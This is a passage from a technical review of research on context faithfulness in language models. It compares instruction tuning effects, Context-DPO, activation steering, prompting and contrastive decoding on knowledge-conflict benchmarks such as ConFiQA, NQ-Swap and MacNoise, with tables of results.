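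Each training example pushes up the score of its correct answer with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that answer. Suppose $p$ starts at 0.1 for a context-critical example and 0.6 for a redundant one. The strengths are then 0.9 and 0.4, so training mostly raises attention to the context. Once the model has learned to read the context, $p$ might be 0.95 and 0.8. The strengths are then 0.05 and 0.2, so the redundant example has the larger effect. In the toy model, that example's subject predicts the answer more strongly than its context does, so moving attention back to the subject is the fastest way to reduce the remaining error. Reliance on the context falls even though no example rewards ignoring a document.

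Goyal and colleagues prove this reversal over two training steps, when only the attention weights change and at least as many examples are context-critical as redundant. Adding examples of pure recall strengthens the pull toward the subject. The proof covers a very small system, but the filtering experiment supports the same explanation in a real model. Llama 2's average attention to the context also rose and then fell during Alpaca training, though the researchers make no causal claim about this. The harm from ordinary demonstrations in GPT-3.5's prompts looks like the same problem at a smaller scale.

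Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that tuned models lose some ability to use the supplied text when the prompt is in the chat format used in their training. Few requests in three common instruction datasets depend on the user's text, and they think models learn from this to give the user's words less weight. Marking the examples that do depend on the text during training improved performance on tasks that need it. Goyal and colleagues also attribute the problem to the composition of the data, but the remedies differ. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that adding more documents won't help if the model has already learned their content.

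### Base models and tuned models compared

If the inversion is general, a finished chat model should follow false text less often than its base model. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three such pairs on facts about athletes, languages, company headquarters and capitals. Each false fact appeared once as a bare sentence and once as a coherent passage with supporting detail. The figures are the percentage of prompts on which the model followed the false text.

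| Model | One false sentence, base → tuned | Coherent passage, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 → 26.3 | 98.3 → 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 → 22.0 | 100.0 → 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 → 36.9 | 99.7 → 99.2 |

Tuning made all three models much more resistant to the bare sentence but hardly changed their response to the coherent passage. Pandere and colleagues regard the resistance as reasonable, since the sentence is false and nothing supports it. They also found that mostly the same attention heads influence the choice before and after tuning. Of the heads that ranked in the top ten in either version, 67% to 82% did so in both. Tuning therefore seems mainly to change how strongly these heads act.

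These results only partly match those of Goyal and colleagues, whose models also became less reliant on invented events described in fluent passages. They used older models, and their passages put the answer at varied positions and may have been harder to read. Instructions could also matter. Afendulev and colleagues explicitly instructed their tuned models to follow the document, and those models accepted nearly every false sentence. But the models were also larger, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

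### Context-DPO

If redundant examples teach a model to rely on memory, a direct remedy is to train on examples where the document and memory disagree and reward the document's answer. Context-DPO, the method of Bi and colleagues, does this with pairs of responses built from ConFiQA:

1. The input $x$ is a passage with one or more false facts, followed by the question.
2. The preferred response $y_w$ states each fact on the false path in a sentence and ends with the document's answer. In the Bobby Moore example, this is Željko Komšić.
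3. The rejected response $y_l$ follows the true path and ends with the memorized answer, Charles III.

Both responses reason step by step in the same format, so the training signal comes from which facts they use. The method then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), a general technique for training on pairs of better and worse responses:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

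Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a response under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. $\Delta(y)$ measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of $y$. As before, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the original.

At the start, $\Delta$ is 0 for both responses, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and training doubles the probability of the Komšić response and halves that of the Charles III response. The two values of $\Delta$ become $\log 2$ and $-\log 2$, $\sigma$ of their difference is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. If training had doubled both probabilities, the loss would still be 0.69. The loss therefore falls only when $\Delta$ for the Komšić response increases relative to $\Delta$ for the Charles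 III response.

The table gives the share of document answers on ConFiQA, in percent. The fine-tuning column is for ordinary training on the preferred responses alone.

| Model | ConFiQA part | Unmodified | Opinion and instruction prompt | Fine-tuning | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | One false fact | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | One false fact | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
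| Mistral-7B | One false fact | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | One false fact | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Several false facts | 38.8 | 50.7 | 39.3 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Several false facts | 21.7 | 13.0 | 23.5 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Several false facts | 14.1 | 26.7 | 13.8 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | Several false facts | 10.0 | 31.0 | 11.5 | 54.9 |

Context-DPO scores highest in every row, though for Llama 2 on several false facts it beats the prompt by only 2 points. Bi and colleagues report relative gains, averaged over the three parts of the benchmark, of 35% for Llama 2, 78% for Llama 3, 151% for Mistral and 280% for Qwen2. These gains are large partly because the starting scores are so low. The 78% figure appears to be a mistake, because Llama 3's three increases average about 99% and 78% is the increase on the multi-hop part alone.

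Ordinary fine-tuning changed results by less than 2 points, and Bi and colleagues conclude that it can't convey the goal of following the context the way a comparison of responses can. But such small changes are surprising for a model trained on the wanted answers, and earlier researchers improved models' use of context by fine-tuning them on swapped passages. This baseline may therefore reflect a light or poorly tuned training run.

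The trained models also did better on tests that Bi and colleagues hadn't trained them on. On swapped Natural Questions, the share of responses containing the document's answer rose from 51–61% to 89–98%. These figures include responses that also contain the memorized answer. For the unmodified Llama 3, the shares containing each answer add up to 130%, so at least 30% of its responses contained both. After Context-DPO, the sum was 107%. On MQuAKE, where the prompt lists edited facts and the question links several of them, the trained models scored 80–83% with five demonstrations, up from 58–75%.

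To check for side effects, Bi and colleagues ran TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, with no document in the prompt. Scores changed by at most 2.2 points, which shows that the models mostly kept their memorized knowledge after training. The test didn't measure whether they can still tell a good document from a bad one, and the preference pairs wouldn't teach them to, because the preferred response always repeats a falsehood.

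### Other training on documents, and its price

Goyal and colleagues tried a remedy similar to Context-DPO, mixing swapped passages into ordinary instruction data. When they added swapped passages equal to 10% of Alpaca, Llama 2 followed the swapped biographies more often but did no better on the altered proverbs, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. Adding 1% to TULU changed little. The benefit therefore seemed limited to tests that resemble the added data. Context-DPO's gain on MQuAKE is some evidence of wider transfer, but MQuAKE also asks for facts that the prompt has altered. Bi and colleagues didn't test anything like the proverbs, where the prompt conflicts with memorized wording rather than a memorized fact.

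Training on a wider range of documents could help with this. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on synthetic questions with four kinds of context. Some contexts state the answer directly, some require reasoning, and some mix useful text with inconsistent text, so the model must work out which parts to use. The fourth kind is counterfactual. It is made by altering facts in the other three kinds, after which GPT-4o writes a question and a passage for each altered fact. As with SHIFT's gates, the model learns from scores on its own responses, whereas DPO compares two responses that researchers prepared in advance. Gao and colleagues cite five projects from 2025 that apply reinforcement learning to faithfulness. Researchers are still producing swapped data for such training, as in *Faithfulness-QA* (2026).

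Training a model to rely on supplied documents can make it perform worse without them. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models trained on examples with supplied text attend to that text more and ground their answers in it better, but store and use less knowledge of their own. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, measured this trade-off by fine-tuning Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were about the question's subject. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when a test document supported the right answer, but worse when it supported a wrong answer or when there was no document.

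This looks like the reverse of the inversion, because here training with documents made models depend on them more. The two findings are compatible if the exam documents mostly contained information the models didn't know, which would make those examples context-critical in Goyal and colleagues' sense. Uzunoglu and colleagues similarly argue that a model gains little from storing an answer in its weights when it can read that answer in the document. They also found that informative documents shift training pressure from the feed-forward blocks to the attention modules.

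Fine-tuning a model to favour supplied text can harm more than its factual recall. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that fine-tuning Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA, on tasks that depend on supplied text made it more faithful but cut its scores for following instructions by 37.9%. Such training makes answers shorter, and graders may prefer longer ones, but this explains only part of the drop, because scores still fell by 22.0% among responses of similar length before and after training.

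## Steering, prompting, decoding and fine-tuning on the same tests

A 30-point gain in one study can't be compared directly with a 10-point gain in another, because the studies start from different scores and use different prompts and scoring rules. Four groups have tested several kinds of methods on the same questions with the same models.

| Study | Prompting | Contrastive decoding | Fine-tuning | Steering |
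|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Opinion wording | COIECD | Context-DPO | ContextFocus |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three demonstrations | CAD, DoLa | None | SpARE and three earlier methods |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three demonstrations | CAD | None | KPI, SpARE, STA |
| Lou and colleagues | None | CK-PLUG | None | Their own vector and seven other methods |

Only the ContextFocus study covers all four kinds, so it is the best place to start.

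### ContextFocus against a prompt and a fine-tuned model

Anand and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on 1,500 questions from each of ConFiQA's three parts, the single-hop QA and the multi-hop MR and MC. They reran Context-DPO and COIECD from the released code. ContextFocus used a multiplier of 2 throughout.

The ordinary prompt already includes a one-sentence instruction to answer according to the given context. The opinion-and-instruction prompt keeps that instruction and attributes the passage to Bob, so the difference between the two prompts measures the effect of mentioning Bob, not the effect of adding an instruction. The figures are the percentage of responses that gave the document's answer.

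| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, QA | Llama-3.1-8B, MR | Llama-3.1-8B, MC | Mistral-7B, QA | Mistral-7B, MR | Mistral-7B, MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 35.3 | 30.2 | 12.5 | 58.9 | 29.3 | 19.7 |
| COIECD | 35.5 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 62.1 | 32.9 | 25.9 |
| Context-DPO | 58.4 | 57.5 | 46.3 | 72.9 | 42.2 | 32.9 |
| ContextFocus | 70.9 | 54.5 | 53.3 | 67.8 | 40.5 | 35.1 |
| Opinion prompt | 70.4 | 36.9 | 30.0 | 66.3 | 42.0 | 37.1 |
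| Prompt and COIECD | 69.7 | 41.9 | 36.6 | 71.0 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Prompt and Context-DPO | 81.1 | 59.8 | 59.1 | 77.4 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| Prompt and ContextFocus | 77.5 | 48.9 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 51.4 | 50.6 |

With 1,500 questions, sampling alone can produce a gap of 3 or 4 points between two methods that score near 50%. Steering (70.9%) and the opinion prompt (70.4%) are therefore tied on single-hop questions with Llama. Both double the unmodified score, and the prompt does so by adding a few words.

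On Llama's multi-hop questions, steering scores 18 points higher than the prompt on MR and 23 points higher on MC. But adding the prompt to steering lowers the score from 54.5% to 48.9% on MR and from 53.3% to 48.6% on MC. The share of memorized answers hardly changes, while responses that match neither answer rise from about 29% to 36% on MR. Raising Llama's steering multiplier from 2 to 3 also led to fewer correct document answers and more answers of neither kind. The prompt and the vector together may push the model too far, in which case a smaller multiplier would work better with the prompt, but Anand and colleagues report no such test.

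On Mistral, steering alone and the prompt alone score within 2 points of each other in all three parts, and the combination scores 7 to 16 points higher than either one.

They also ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama, without Context-DPO or COIECD.

| Llama-3.1-70B | QA | MR | MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47.3 | 37.1 | 28.8 |
| ContextFocus | 65.9 | 47.3 | 40.9 |
| Opinion prompt | 64.0 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
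| Prompt and ContextFocus | 74.7 | 54.5 | 53.4 |

Here the prompt alone beats steering alone in both multi-hop parts, by 5 and 10 points. With the prompt in place, steering adds almost 11 points on single-hop questions but only 2.4 and 2.8 on the multi-hop parts, both within sampling error. Steering also helps the larger model less, raising scores on MC by 12 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and 41 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect steering to overtake prompting as models grow.

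The ContextFocus abstract describes steering as complementary to prompting and still effective on larger models. Both claims are true in a sense. Adding steering to the prompt raises the score in all nine comparisons, though sometimes by very little. The abstract doesn't mention that adding the prompt to steering lowers the score in two of the nine, or that prompting alone does better than steering on the hardest questions with the largest model.

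### How fair the comparison is to fine-tuning and decoding

Context-DPO with the opinion prompt scores highest in all six columns for the two smaller models. Without the prompt, steering and Context-DPO each score highest in three of the six, some by small margins.

Context-DPO trained on 13,500 examples from ConFiQA's training split, so it had seen questions built the same way as the test questions, while the steering vector came from NQ-Swap. Despite this disadvantage, steering beat Context-DPO by 12 points on single-hop questions with Llama. But the vectors that Anand and colleagues built from ConFiQA's training split did worse than Context-DPO in every part of the test.

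| Llama-3.1-8B, no opinion prompt | QA | MR | MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, vector from NQ-Swap | 70.9 | 54.5 | 53.3 |
| Steering, vector from ConFiQA | 55.1 | 43.6 | 25.6 |
| Context-DPO, trained on ConFiQA | 58.4 | 57.5 | 46.3 |

On MC, a steering vector built from one data source scores half as high as a vector built from another, so a developer who uses whatever data is at hand could get either result.

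The better method also depends on whether we compare memorization ratios or correct answers. Llama gives fewer memorized answers with steering than with Context-DPO. On MC, the rates are 10.2% with steering alone and 17.3% with Context-DPO and the opinion prompt. Steering therefore has the better memorization ratio, at 16.1% against 22.7%, but Context-DPO with the prompt gives the document's answer more often, at 59.1% against 53.3%. Steering seems to be better at suppressing memory, and fine-tuning better at producing the right words from the passage.

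Some of the rerun results also differ from earlier ones. With Context-DPO, Bi and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B's score on single-hop questions from 35.8% to 69.7%, while the rerun by Anand and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 35.3% to 58.4%. Anand and colleagues say they don't expect to match the original numbers because they used newer versions of the models. The results for the opinion prompt differ far more. It lowered Llama-3-8B's score slightly in the Context-DPO study, to 32.7%, but doubled Llama-3.1-8B's score in the rerun. The models are closely related and the prompt wording is nearly the same, so a prompt's success on one model is poor evidence that it will help another.

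COIECD represents contrastive decoding in this comparison, and it gains between 0 and 6 points without the prompt. It is a weak representative because, in the AdaCAD study, it made no difference to Llama-3-70B's score on NQ-Swap, while CAD raised that score by 28 points. ConFiQA's questions all contain a conflict, so CAD would probably have scored higher than COIECD here. The results show that steering beats COIECD, but they are weaker evidence about contrastive decoding in general.

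### What each method costs

Anand and colleagues measured how long each method took to generate its answers and averaged the times over the three parts of ConFiQA. The time per token in the table is the decoding time divided by the number of tokens in the final answer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: tokens | Seconds | Milliseconds per token | Mistral-7B: tokens | Seconds | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
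| Unmodified | 31.2 | 1.91 | 61 | 27.1 | 1.16 | 43 |
| COIECD | 36.1 | 5.00 | 139 | 27.8 | 4.25 | 153 |
| Context-DPO | 28.1 | 1.80 | 64 | 33.1 | 2.07 | 63 |
| ContextFocus | 15.6 | 1.25 | 80 | 24.9 | 1.18 | 47 |

COIECD is by far the slowest method. Anand and colleagues count three passes through the model for each answer, whereas the COIECD paper describes twice the computation of ordinary decoding. The extra passes make COIECD take 2.6 times as long as the unmodified Llama and 3.7 times as long as the unmodified Mistral.

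The steered Llama finishes a third sooner than the unmodified one, but only because its answers are half as long, and it takes more time per token. Adding one vector to an activation takes almost no arithmetic, so the most likely explanation is that each answer has a fixed overhead, which is spread over fewer tokens when answers are shorter. On Mistral, where steering shortens answers only slightly, the steered and unmodified models take the same time. The timings are rough. The Mistral model trained with Context-DPO took almost 50% longer than the original, although the two have the same design and should run at the same speed per token unless the training left extra adapter weights in place.

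The cost of preparation differs more. The vector took 0.22 hours on one A100 GPU with 1,500 examples, while fine-tuning took 5.58 hours with 13,500, which is a ratio of about 25. Most of that ratio comes from the number of examples. On equal data the vector is two to three times as fast:

| Examples | Building the vector | Fine-tuning with Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.22 hours | 0.53 hours |
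| 13,500 | 1.97 hours | 5.58 hours |

Nobody measured how well Context-DPO works with only 1,500 examples. Anand and colleagues left this out because the method isn't meant to be trained on so few, but a small training run might be good enough, and it would take about the same resources as the vector.

The 0.22 hours also leave out the search for the best layer, which tested 200 questions at each of Llama's 32 layers. At 1.25 seconds per answer, generating the 6,400 answers one at a time would take about 2.2 hours, ten times as long as building the vector. Running many questions at once would shorten this. Even without that, the search and the vector together would take less than half as long as the fine-tuning run, and a developer has to do the setup for either method only once per model.

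The compute needed to prepare an SAE method depends on whether public SAEs exist. Where they do, SpARE needs only a few hundred recorded activations. Where they don't, training them took Zhao and colleagues about 300 GPU-hours per layer, more than 50 times as many as the Context-DPO run. A prompt takes no compute to prepare and adds about a dozen words to each request.

### SpARE against demonstrations and contrastive decoding

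Zhao and colleagues compared SpARE with seven other methods on NQ-Swap and MacNoise, but not with fine-tuning. Their demonstrations baseline changes the three worked examples at the start of the prompt to ones in which the passage contradicts memory and the answer follows the passage. The table also includes two of the earlier steering methods, ActAdd and TaskVec. ActAdd adds the average activation from document-following cases and subtracts the average from memory-following cases. TaskVec replaces the activation with the document-following average. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the document's answer.

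| Method | NQ-Swap: Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B | MacNoise: Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 42.7 | 41.7 | 46.0 | 69.4 | 62.4 | 59.3 |
| ActAdd | 51.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| TaskVec | 41.9 | 38.3 | 45.5 | 88.5 | 86.9 | 59.3 |
| CAD | 65.7 | 54.7 | 63.1 | 78.7 | 70.1 | 64.1 |
| Demonstrations | 73.4 | 63.3 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 47.5 | 47.2 |
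| SpARE | 77.7 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

SpARE scores highest in every column and in all six tests of steering toward memory, but its lead is often small. On NQ-Swap it beats prompting with three demonstrations by 4 to 6 points, and the scores for that prompting vary by 3 to 4 points with the choice of examples. On MacNoise with Llama-2-7B it beats TaskVec by less than half a point.

The demonstrations were meant to show the model that it should follow the passage, but they lowered the score on MacNoise by 12 to 18 points. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why. Swapped demonstrations helped a great deal in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, who used up to 16 examples and picked the ones most similar to each question. Three random examples are a weak version of that method, so SpARE's lead over demonstrations may depend on how carefully they are chosen.

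CAD was tuned on fairly equal terms. Zhao and colleagues used the same held-out questions for every method and tried 31 strengths for CAD, settling on 0.6 for the Llama models and 0.3 for Gemma when steering toward the document. They chose settings by how many answers each method switched from one source to the other rather than by overall score. This could favour a method that switches many answers but spoils others.

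The comparison may have put ActAdd at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues searched for its best layer but describe no search over its strength, while they tuned SpARE's strength and applied it to four to six layers at once. SpARE's lead of 18 to 28 points over ActAdd is their main evidence that splitting activations into features works better than adding a plain vector, but part of that lead could come from the extra layers and tuning. Both averages in ActAdd's contrast also come from prompts that contain a document, unlike in the contrast that ContextFocus and Lou and colleagues use.

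### The same baselines on questions the model had failed

Zhang and colleagues compared their own method, KPI, with reruns of demonstrations, CAD and SpARE. They also included STA, which picks SAE features by how strongly and how often they are active and edits the same layers as SpARE. Their test contains only questions on which the model had ignored the document. The figures are the percentage of these questions on which each method switched the model to the document's answer.

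| Method | NQ-Swap: Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | MacNoise: Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 22.8 | 16.0 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 15.5 | 7.5 |
| CAD | 8.2 | 14.7 | 11.5 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| STA | 61.2 | 24.0 | 31.7 | 47.2 | 38.3 | 14.8 |
| SpARE | 68.8 | 48.8 | 69.5 | 55.7 | 54.3 | 43.0 |
| KPI | 72.8 | 50.7 | 79.3 | 63.8 | 58.5 | 75.8 |

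On NQ-Swap with Llama-3-8B, the gap between SpARE and demonstrations is 4 points in the SpARE study and 46 points in the study by Zhang and colleagues. They tested the baselines fairly, trying 15 strengths for CAD and reporting the best of five sets of demonstrations.

Most of the difference probably comes from which questions the test contains. In the SpARE study the unmodified Llama-3-8B gave the document's answer to 43% of questions, the memorized answer to 27% and something else to the remaining 31%. Suppose that the switching rates measured by Zhang and colleagues applied to the 27%:

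| Method | Total gain in the SpARE study | Gain from memorized answers, at the rates above |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | 23.0 | 2.2 |
| Demonstrations | 30.7 | 6.1 |
| SpARE | 35.0 | 18.3 |

On this estimate, CAD and demonstrations got most of their gains from questions where the model had given neither answer. Many of its responses to those questions may have been right but badly formatted. Exact match would count them as wrong, and a better example or a stronger push toward the passage could fix the format. Zhang and colleagues used another language model to judge responses. It would have accepted these at the start, so the questions would not have been in the test.

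The estimate can't be exactly right. It would require demonstrations to correct 25 of the 31 points of other answers, which seems too many. CAD also ran at a slightly different strength, and Zhang and colleagues used only inputs of up to 256 tokens. Still, it's clear enough that SpARE overrides a firmly remembered fact much more often than three demonstrations or CAD, and that its advantage shrinks when the test also includes questions with no conflict between the document and the model's memory.

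### Eight methods rerun on instruction-tuned models

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou and colleagues tested their own vector and eight published methods on four instruction-tuned models. The table shows the percentage-point gain in document answers on NQ-Swap for seven of the eight published methods. CCS is the single direction that Minder and colleagues found, CK-PLUG adjusts the next-token probabilities, and CSKS steers using separate proxy models.

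| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified score | 49.4 | 36.7 | 52.6 | 45.8 |
| ContextFocus | +7.4 | +5.6 | +5.5 | +5.4 |
| CCS | +2.9 | +9.4 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| CSKS | +7.8 | +13.0 | +10.3 | +11.0 |
| CK-PLUG | +4.0 | +18.5 | +11.7 | +11.9 |
| PH3 | +3.0 | +14.8 | +1.7 | +3.3 |
| JuICE | +5.1 | +11.7 | +14.3 | +12.5 |
| SpARE | +3.3 | +17.7 | +15.7 | +10.1 |
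| Lou and colleagues' vector | +6.1 | +19.3 | +12.8 | +14.4 |

No method is best on every test. Averaged over the four models and both NQ-Swap and MacNoise, the vector gains 11.7 points when pushing models toward the document, SpARE 10.6, JuICE about 10 and ContextFocus under 5. When pushing models toward memory, the vector gains 19.2 points, JuICE 17.3 and SpARE 16.8. SpARE, which edits SAE features, performs about as well as the plain vector here, but in its own study it was far ahead of ActAdd, another plain vector method.

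The differences among the top methods are too small to rank them. Control vectors made from random splits of the data varied by 2 to 3 points between seeds on NQ-Swap. Lou and colleagues also tried applying their own vector before the feed-forward block instead of after it, and retuned its strength. This raised Mistral's document score from 60.2% to 71.1%, above every method in the main comparison, and cut Gemma's memory score from 80.9% to 33.8%. If one implementation choice can change a method's scores that much, a 2-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better. It is weaker still because the implementation appendix doesn't list the layers or strengths used for the eight baselines, or the SAEs used for SpARE.

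The table in the paper also contains mistakes. It marks the 55.5% from the paper's own method as the best document score for Llama on NQ-Swap, although CSKS has 57.2% and ContextFocus 56.8%. It swaps the citations for PH3 and JuICE. It also credits CK-PLUG to the SpARE paper, though the method appears to come from *Parameters vs. Context* by Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), which is in the reference list. Zhang and colleagues similarly credit STA to two different papers in different sections. These errors don't make the scores wrong, but because the paper lists no settings, they make it harder to tell which code produced each row.

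### Why SpARE's results differ

SpARE gains 35 points toward the document in one study and 3.3 in another, on the same dataset and with related models.

| Study | Model | Questions in the test | What counts as success | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | All the swapped questions | Exact match | 42.7 → 77.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Only those where the model ignored the document | A language model's judgement | 0.3 → 68.8 |
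| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Only those where the model ignored the document | A language model's judgement | 0.0 → 48.8 |
| Lou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Only those the model can answer without the passage | Contains the document's answer and not the memorized one | 49.4 → 52.7 |

Some of this is due to the model. In a single study, the share of answers that SpARE switched was 20 points lower in Llama-3.1-8B than in Llama-3-8B, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the quality of the SAEs. The share may drop more between a base model and an instruction-tuned one, because the public SAEs for Llama 3.1 come from the base model.

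But a broken SAE can't fully explain SpARE's weak result, since SpARE raised the same instruction-tuned model's memorized answers by 25 points, the largest gain of any method in that column. The other methods in the table also did badly at pushing this model toward the document, and none gained more than 8 points. ContextFocus gained 7.4 points in this test but 19.9 in its own study, with the same model and dataset. Since methods that use no SAE also did badly, the cause is more likely to lie in the test than in the method.

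The choice of questions is one possible explanation. Lou and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer from memory. The SpARE test probably also includes questions about facts the model doesn't know, where no memorized answer competes with the passage.

Scoring may also affect the results, because Lou and colleagues count a response only if it contains the document's answer and leaves out the memorized one. Instruction-tuned models often write sentences such as "the passage says 1999, but the first comic appeared in 1984", which count as following neither the document nor memory. An edit that adds the document's answer without removing the memorized one therefore gets no credit. Zhao and colleagues' prompts contain three worked examples that teach the model to reply with only a name or date, which leaves little room for mixed answers. Short answers also suit SpARE because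 its edit acts most directly on the first token. If that token is "The", the edit may be less effective.

These differences appear even without steering. On MacNoise, the unmodified Llama-3-8B gave the document's answer 69.4% of the time in the SpARE study, while the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so 27.3% of the time in Lou and colleagues' test.

Tuning is the hardest factor to judge. Zhao and colleagues tuned SpARE for each model. Zhang and colleagues tuned it for Llama-3.1-8B, and their settings were quite different from those for Llama-3-8B. If Lou and colleagues reused published settings on models that Zhao and colleagues never tested, a low score would not be surprising. On FaithEval, mismatched settings taken from another dataset cut both Llama models' scores by more than half.

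The 35-point gain is therefore a fair measure of SpARE on short answers from a base model with good SAEs and tuned settings, and the 3.3-point gain suggests how much smaller the benefit can be when those conditions change. Nobody has varied one condition at a time, for example by scoring the same steered outputs with each of the three rules.

### The missing instruction baseline

Three of the four studies never test the simplest method, which is to tell the model to follow the document. Zhao and colleagues use only demonstrations as a prompting baseline for SpARE. The "instruction-based method" in Zhang and colleagues' study consists of worked examples. Lou and colleagues have no prompting baseline, and their prompts contain only the passage, the question and the word "Answer".

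The first two studies are partly excused because they steer base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions and are naturally prompted with worked examples. That excuse doesn't cover Lou and colleagues, whose four models are all instruction-tuned. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, a plain instruction raised Llama-2-7B-chat's document answers on swapped questions from 50.8% to 77.7%, a gain of 27 points. The largest gain toward the document in Lou and colleagues' comparison of methods is 19.3 points. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is large enough that steering results on chat models should be compared with those from a plain instruction.

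In Anand and colleagues' study, by contrast, every prompt includes the instruction, so the results show what steering adds to it but not how much the instruction itself contributes.

The same complaint has come up outside this literature. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) subtitled their paper *AxBench* "Steering LLMs? Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". They study steering toward specific concepts, not choosing between a document and memory, so their result doesn't settle the question here.

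## What happens when there is no conflict or the document is wrong

A method's gains on conflict tests don't show how it affects questions where the document and the model agree, or how much harm it causes when the document is false. A deployed retrieval system encounters both cases, and a method that is always on affects its answers in both.

### Accuracy on questions without a conflict

Zhang and colleagues steered three models on questions the models already answered correctly without steering, with passages that didn't contradict their memorized knowledge. The table shows percentages of correct answers, so any drop is damage from steering.

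| Model | Test | Unsteered | SpARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap | 99.8 | 88.2 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap | 99.0 | 84.5 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | NQ-Swap | 100.0 | 76.8 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | MacNoise | 99.3 | 82.8 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MacNoise | 100.0 | 82.0 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MacNoise | 99.5 | 95.3 | 95.5 |

SpARE loses 15 points on average and KPI loses 3. Tuning may contribute to the difference, along with SpARE's larger feature set. Zhang and colleagues sometimes gave up KPI's strongest setting when it did more harm in these checks, but they don't describe doing the same for SpARE.

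They also tested for damage on unrelated tasks. Editing the last prompt token changed scores on the MMLU exam by less than 1 point. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Gemma fell from 62.6% to 55.4% with SpARE's NQ-Swap settings and to 61.6% with KPI's. When they edited every token instead, SpARE cut MMLU scores from 64–70% to 23–30%, about the level of guessing, and the models began to write fragments of web addresses. KPI kept MMLU scores at 60–67%.

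In an easier test, Zhao and colleagues sorted conflict questions by the source the unsteered model used, then steered the model toward that same source. A harmless edit would leave every answer unchanged. SpARE preserved answers about as well as worked examples in the prompt did, and better than the other activation-editing methods. CAD preserved document answers best but lost many memorized ones. These results don't contradict the losses in the table, because every passage in this test conflicts with memory. An edit that preserves answers in those cases can still change them when the passage and memory agree.

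Adding a single vector also has a drawback. Lou and colleagues tested their vector on questions that the unsteered models always got right, with no conflicting passage in the prompt.

| Test | Accuracy when steering toward memory | Accuracy when steering toward the document |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 98.0 | 85.5 |
| MacNoise | 80.8 | 86.7 |
| MemoTrap | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| CounterFact | 88.8 | 91.7 |

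Steering toward the document causes larger losses only on ParaConflict, although Lou and colleagues write that it does so on more than one dataset. The loss of up to 19 points when steering toward memory is surprising, since a model with no conflicting passage should already be answering from memory. On these prompts, the vector probably pushes the model past the state it should restore.

The best evidence on contrastive decoding comes from TriState-Bench, which Jiang and colleagues built from 6,471 facts. They asked each model three versions of every question without a document, and counted a fact as known only if the model got all three right and unknown only if it got all three wrong. The table gives exact-match scores on 400 known facts per model, each supplied with a correct passage.

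| Model | Ordinary decoding | CAD | COIECD | AdaCAD | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.8 | 21.3 | 35.0 | 48.5 | 30.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.8 | 25.0 | 72.8 | 83.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0 | 36.3 | 56.8 | 82.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 93.8 | 72.5 | 84.0 | 93.3 | 85.5 |

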